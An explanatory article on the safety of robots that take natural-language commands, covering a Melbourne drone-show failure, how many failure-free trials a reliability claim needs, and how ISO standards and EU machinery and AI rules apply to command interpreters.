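A drone show in Melbourne lost 427 of its 500 drones. Its pilot used a computer screen, not natural language. The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 15.6 knots, and the crew measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level in the last 40 minutes. Higher up, in the show area, the wind was more than twice the limit. The control software displayed the wind speed at the drones but gave no alarm, and the pilot didn't know the display existed.

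There was still time to prevent most of the damage. Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were reporting errors indicating they were out of position, and another 78 reported the same in the next 30 seconds. The swarm then automatically flew out over the water with about a quarter of the drones already in the wrong place. A rule that blocks this move when the wind is over the limit, or when more than a few drones are out of position, would probably have kept the swarm above the launch site. The company has since added test flights to measure the wind and several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

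The pilot's first command to hold position did nothing because no drones were selected. A second command, five seconds later, reached all the drones that were still connected. Less than a minute after that, the computer began to lose contact with almost 400 of them, and most ended up in the harbour.

A language interface could repeat the selection error. If an operator says "hold" without naming a robot, a system trained to resolve ambiguity might ask "Which robots?" Asking for clarification is appropriate for most commands, but "hold" without a named robot should always apply to all of them. The operator can release individual robots afterwards.

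### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a team has carried out n commands without a dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To claim that fewer than one in 1,000 commands fail, developers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total. At 40 commands a shift, 3,000 trials take 75 shifts.

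The published robot tests are far smaller. RoboGuard's perfect record on 35 harmful requests to a real robot is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%. The drone-assisted spill test had one failure in six runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 58%. Tests of this size can show that an approach works at all, or that it beats a much worse alternative, but they can't support a claim of high reliability.

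The trials also have to be independent and representative. Repeating the pallet command 3,000 times mostly tests one sentence. The trials should cover different operators, accents, loads, floor conditions and numbers of people, in roughly the proportions the robots will meet. Developers must also count every run, which rules out a selected series like the one with replacement runs at Innopolis. If they switch to a new language model halfway through, the earlier trials tested a different system.

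An injury rate of one in 1,000 commands is much too high, since at 40 commands a shift it would mean an injury about every 25 shifts. To show a rate below one in a million, the warehouse would need about three million commands without an injury, or 75,000 shifts. No company can run that many tests before deployment, so it has to rely on parts whose failures engineers can analyse separately, such as brakes, laser scanners and stop circuits, and make sure that they work whatever the language model produces.

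### What standards and European law require

Machine-safety standards already take this approach. ISO 10218, whose two parts were revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, mostly arms, and the installations around them. ISO 3691-4 (2023 edition) covers driverless industrial trucks and is the closer fit for R1, R2 and R3. It includes requirements for braking, emergency stops and detecting people in the truck's path. Both standards set reliability requirements for safety functions, but neither has specific rules for commands that a language model interprets. Manufacturers still have to consider misread commands in their risk assessments, like any other source of unexpected movement.

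The main law in Europe will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. In a guide for manufacturers, HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, describes the regulation's requirement that a supervisor be able to receive information remotely from autonomous mobile machinery, and discusses it together with safe remote stopping. Amazon plans to bring its conversational Proteus to Europe in the first half of 2027, so the regulation will probably cover most or all of that deployment.

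The rules for artificial intelligence in machinery are still incomplete. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from most of the direct requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules for high-risk AI systems that are safety components of machines or are themselves machines. These must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Until the new requirements apply, a robot that takes spoken orders has to meet the general machinery requirements but not these AI-specific ones.

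It is debatable whether the program that interprets commands will count as a safety component. The amended definition includes any component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Under the regulation's introductory text, AI that serves only purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience does not have a safety function. A manufacturer could argue that turning "bring the pallets to the dock" into a plan is automation. But if a misread command could send R1 into a group of people and nothing else would stop it, the program seems to meet the part of the definition about failure.

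The argument for calling the interpreter a safety component is stronger when the language model sets the distance for "stay well away from the gate", because that distance exists to protect people. If engineers set the minimum distance and a separate scanner stops R1 when someone is in its path, a misread command is much less likely to hurt anyone, and the manufacturer has a better case that the interpreter is not a safety component.
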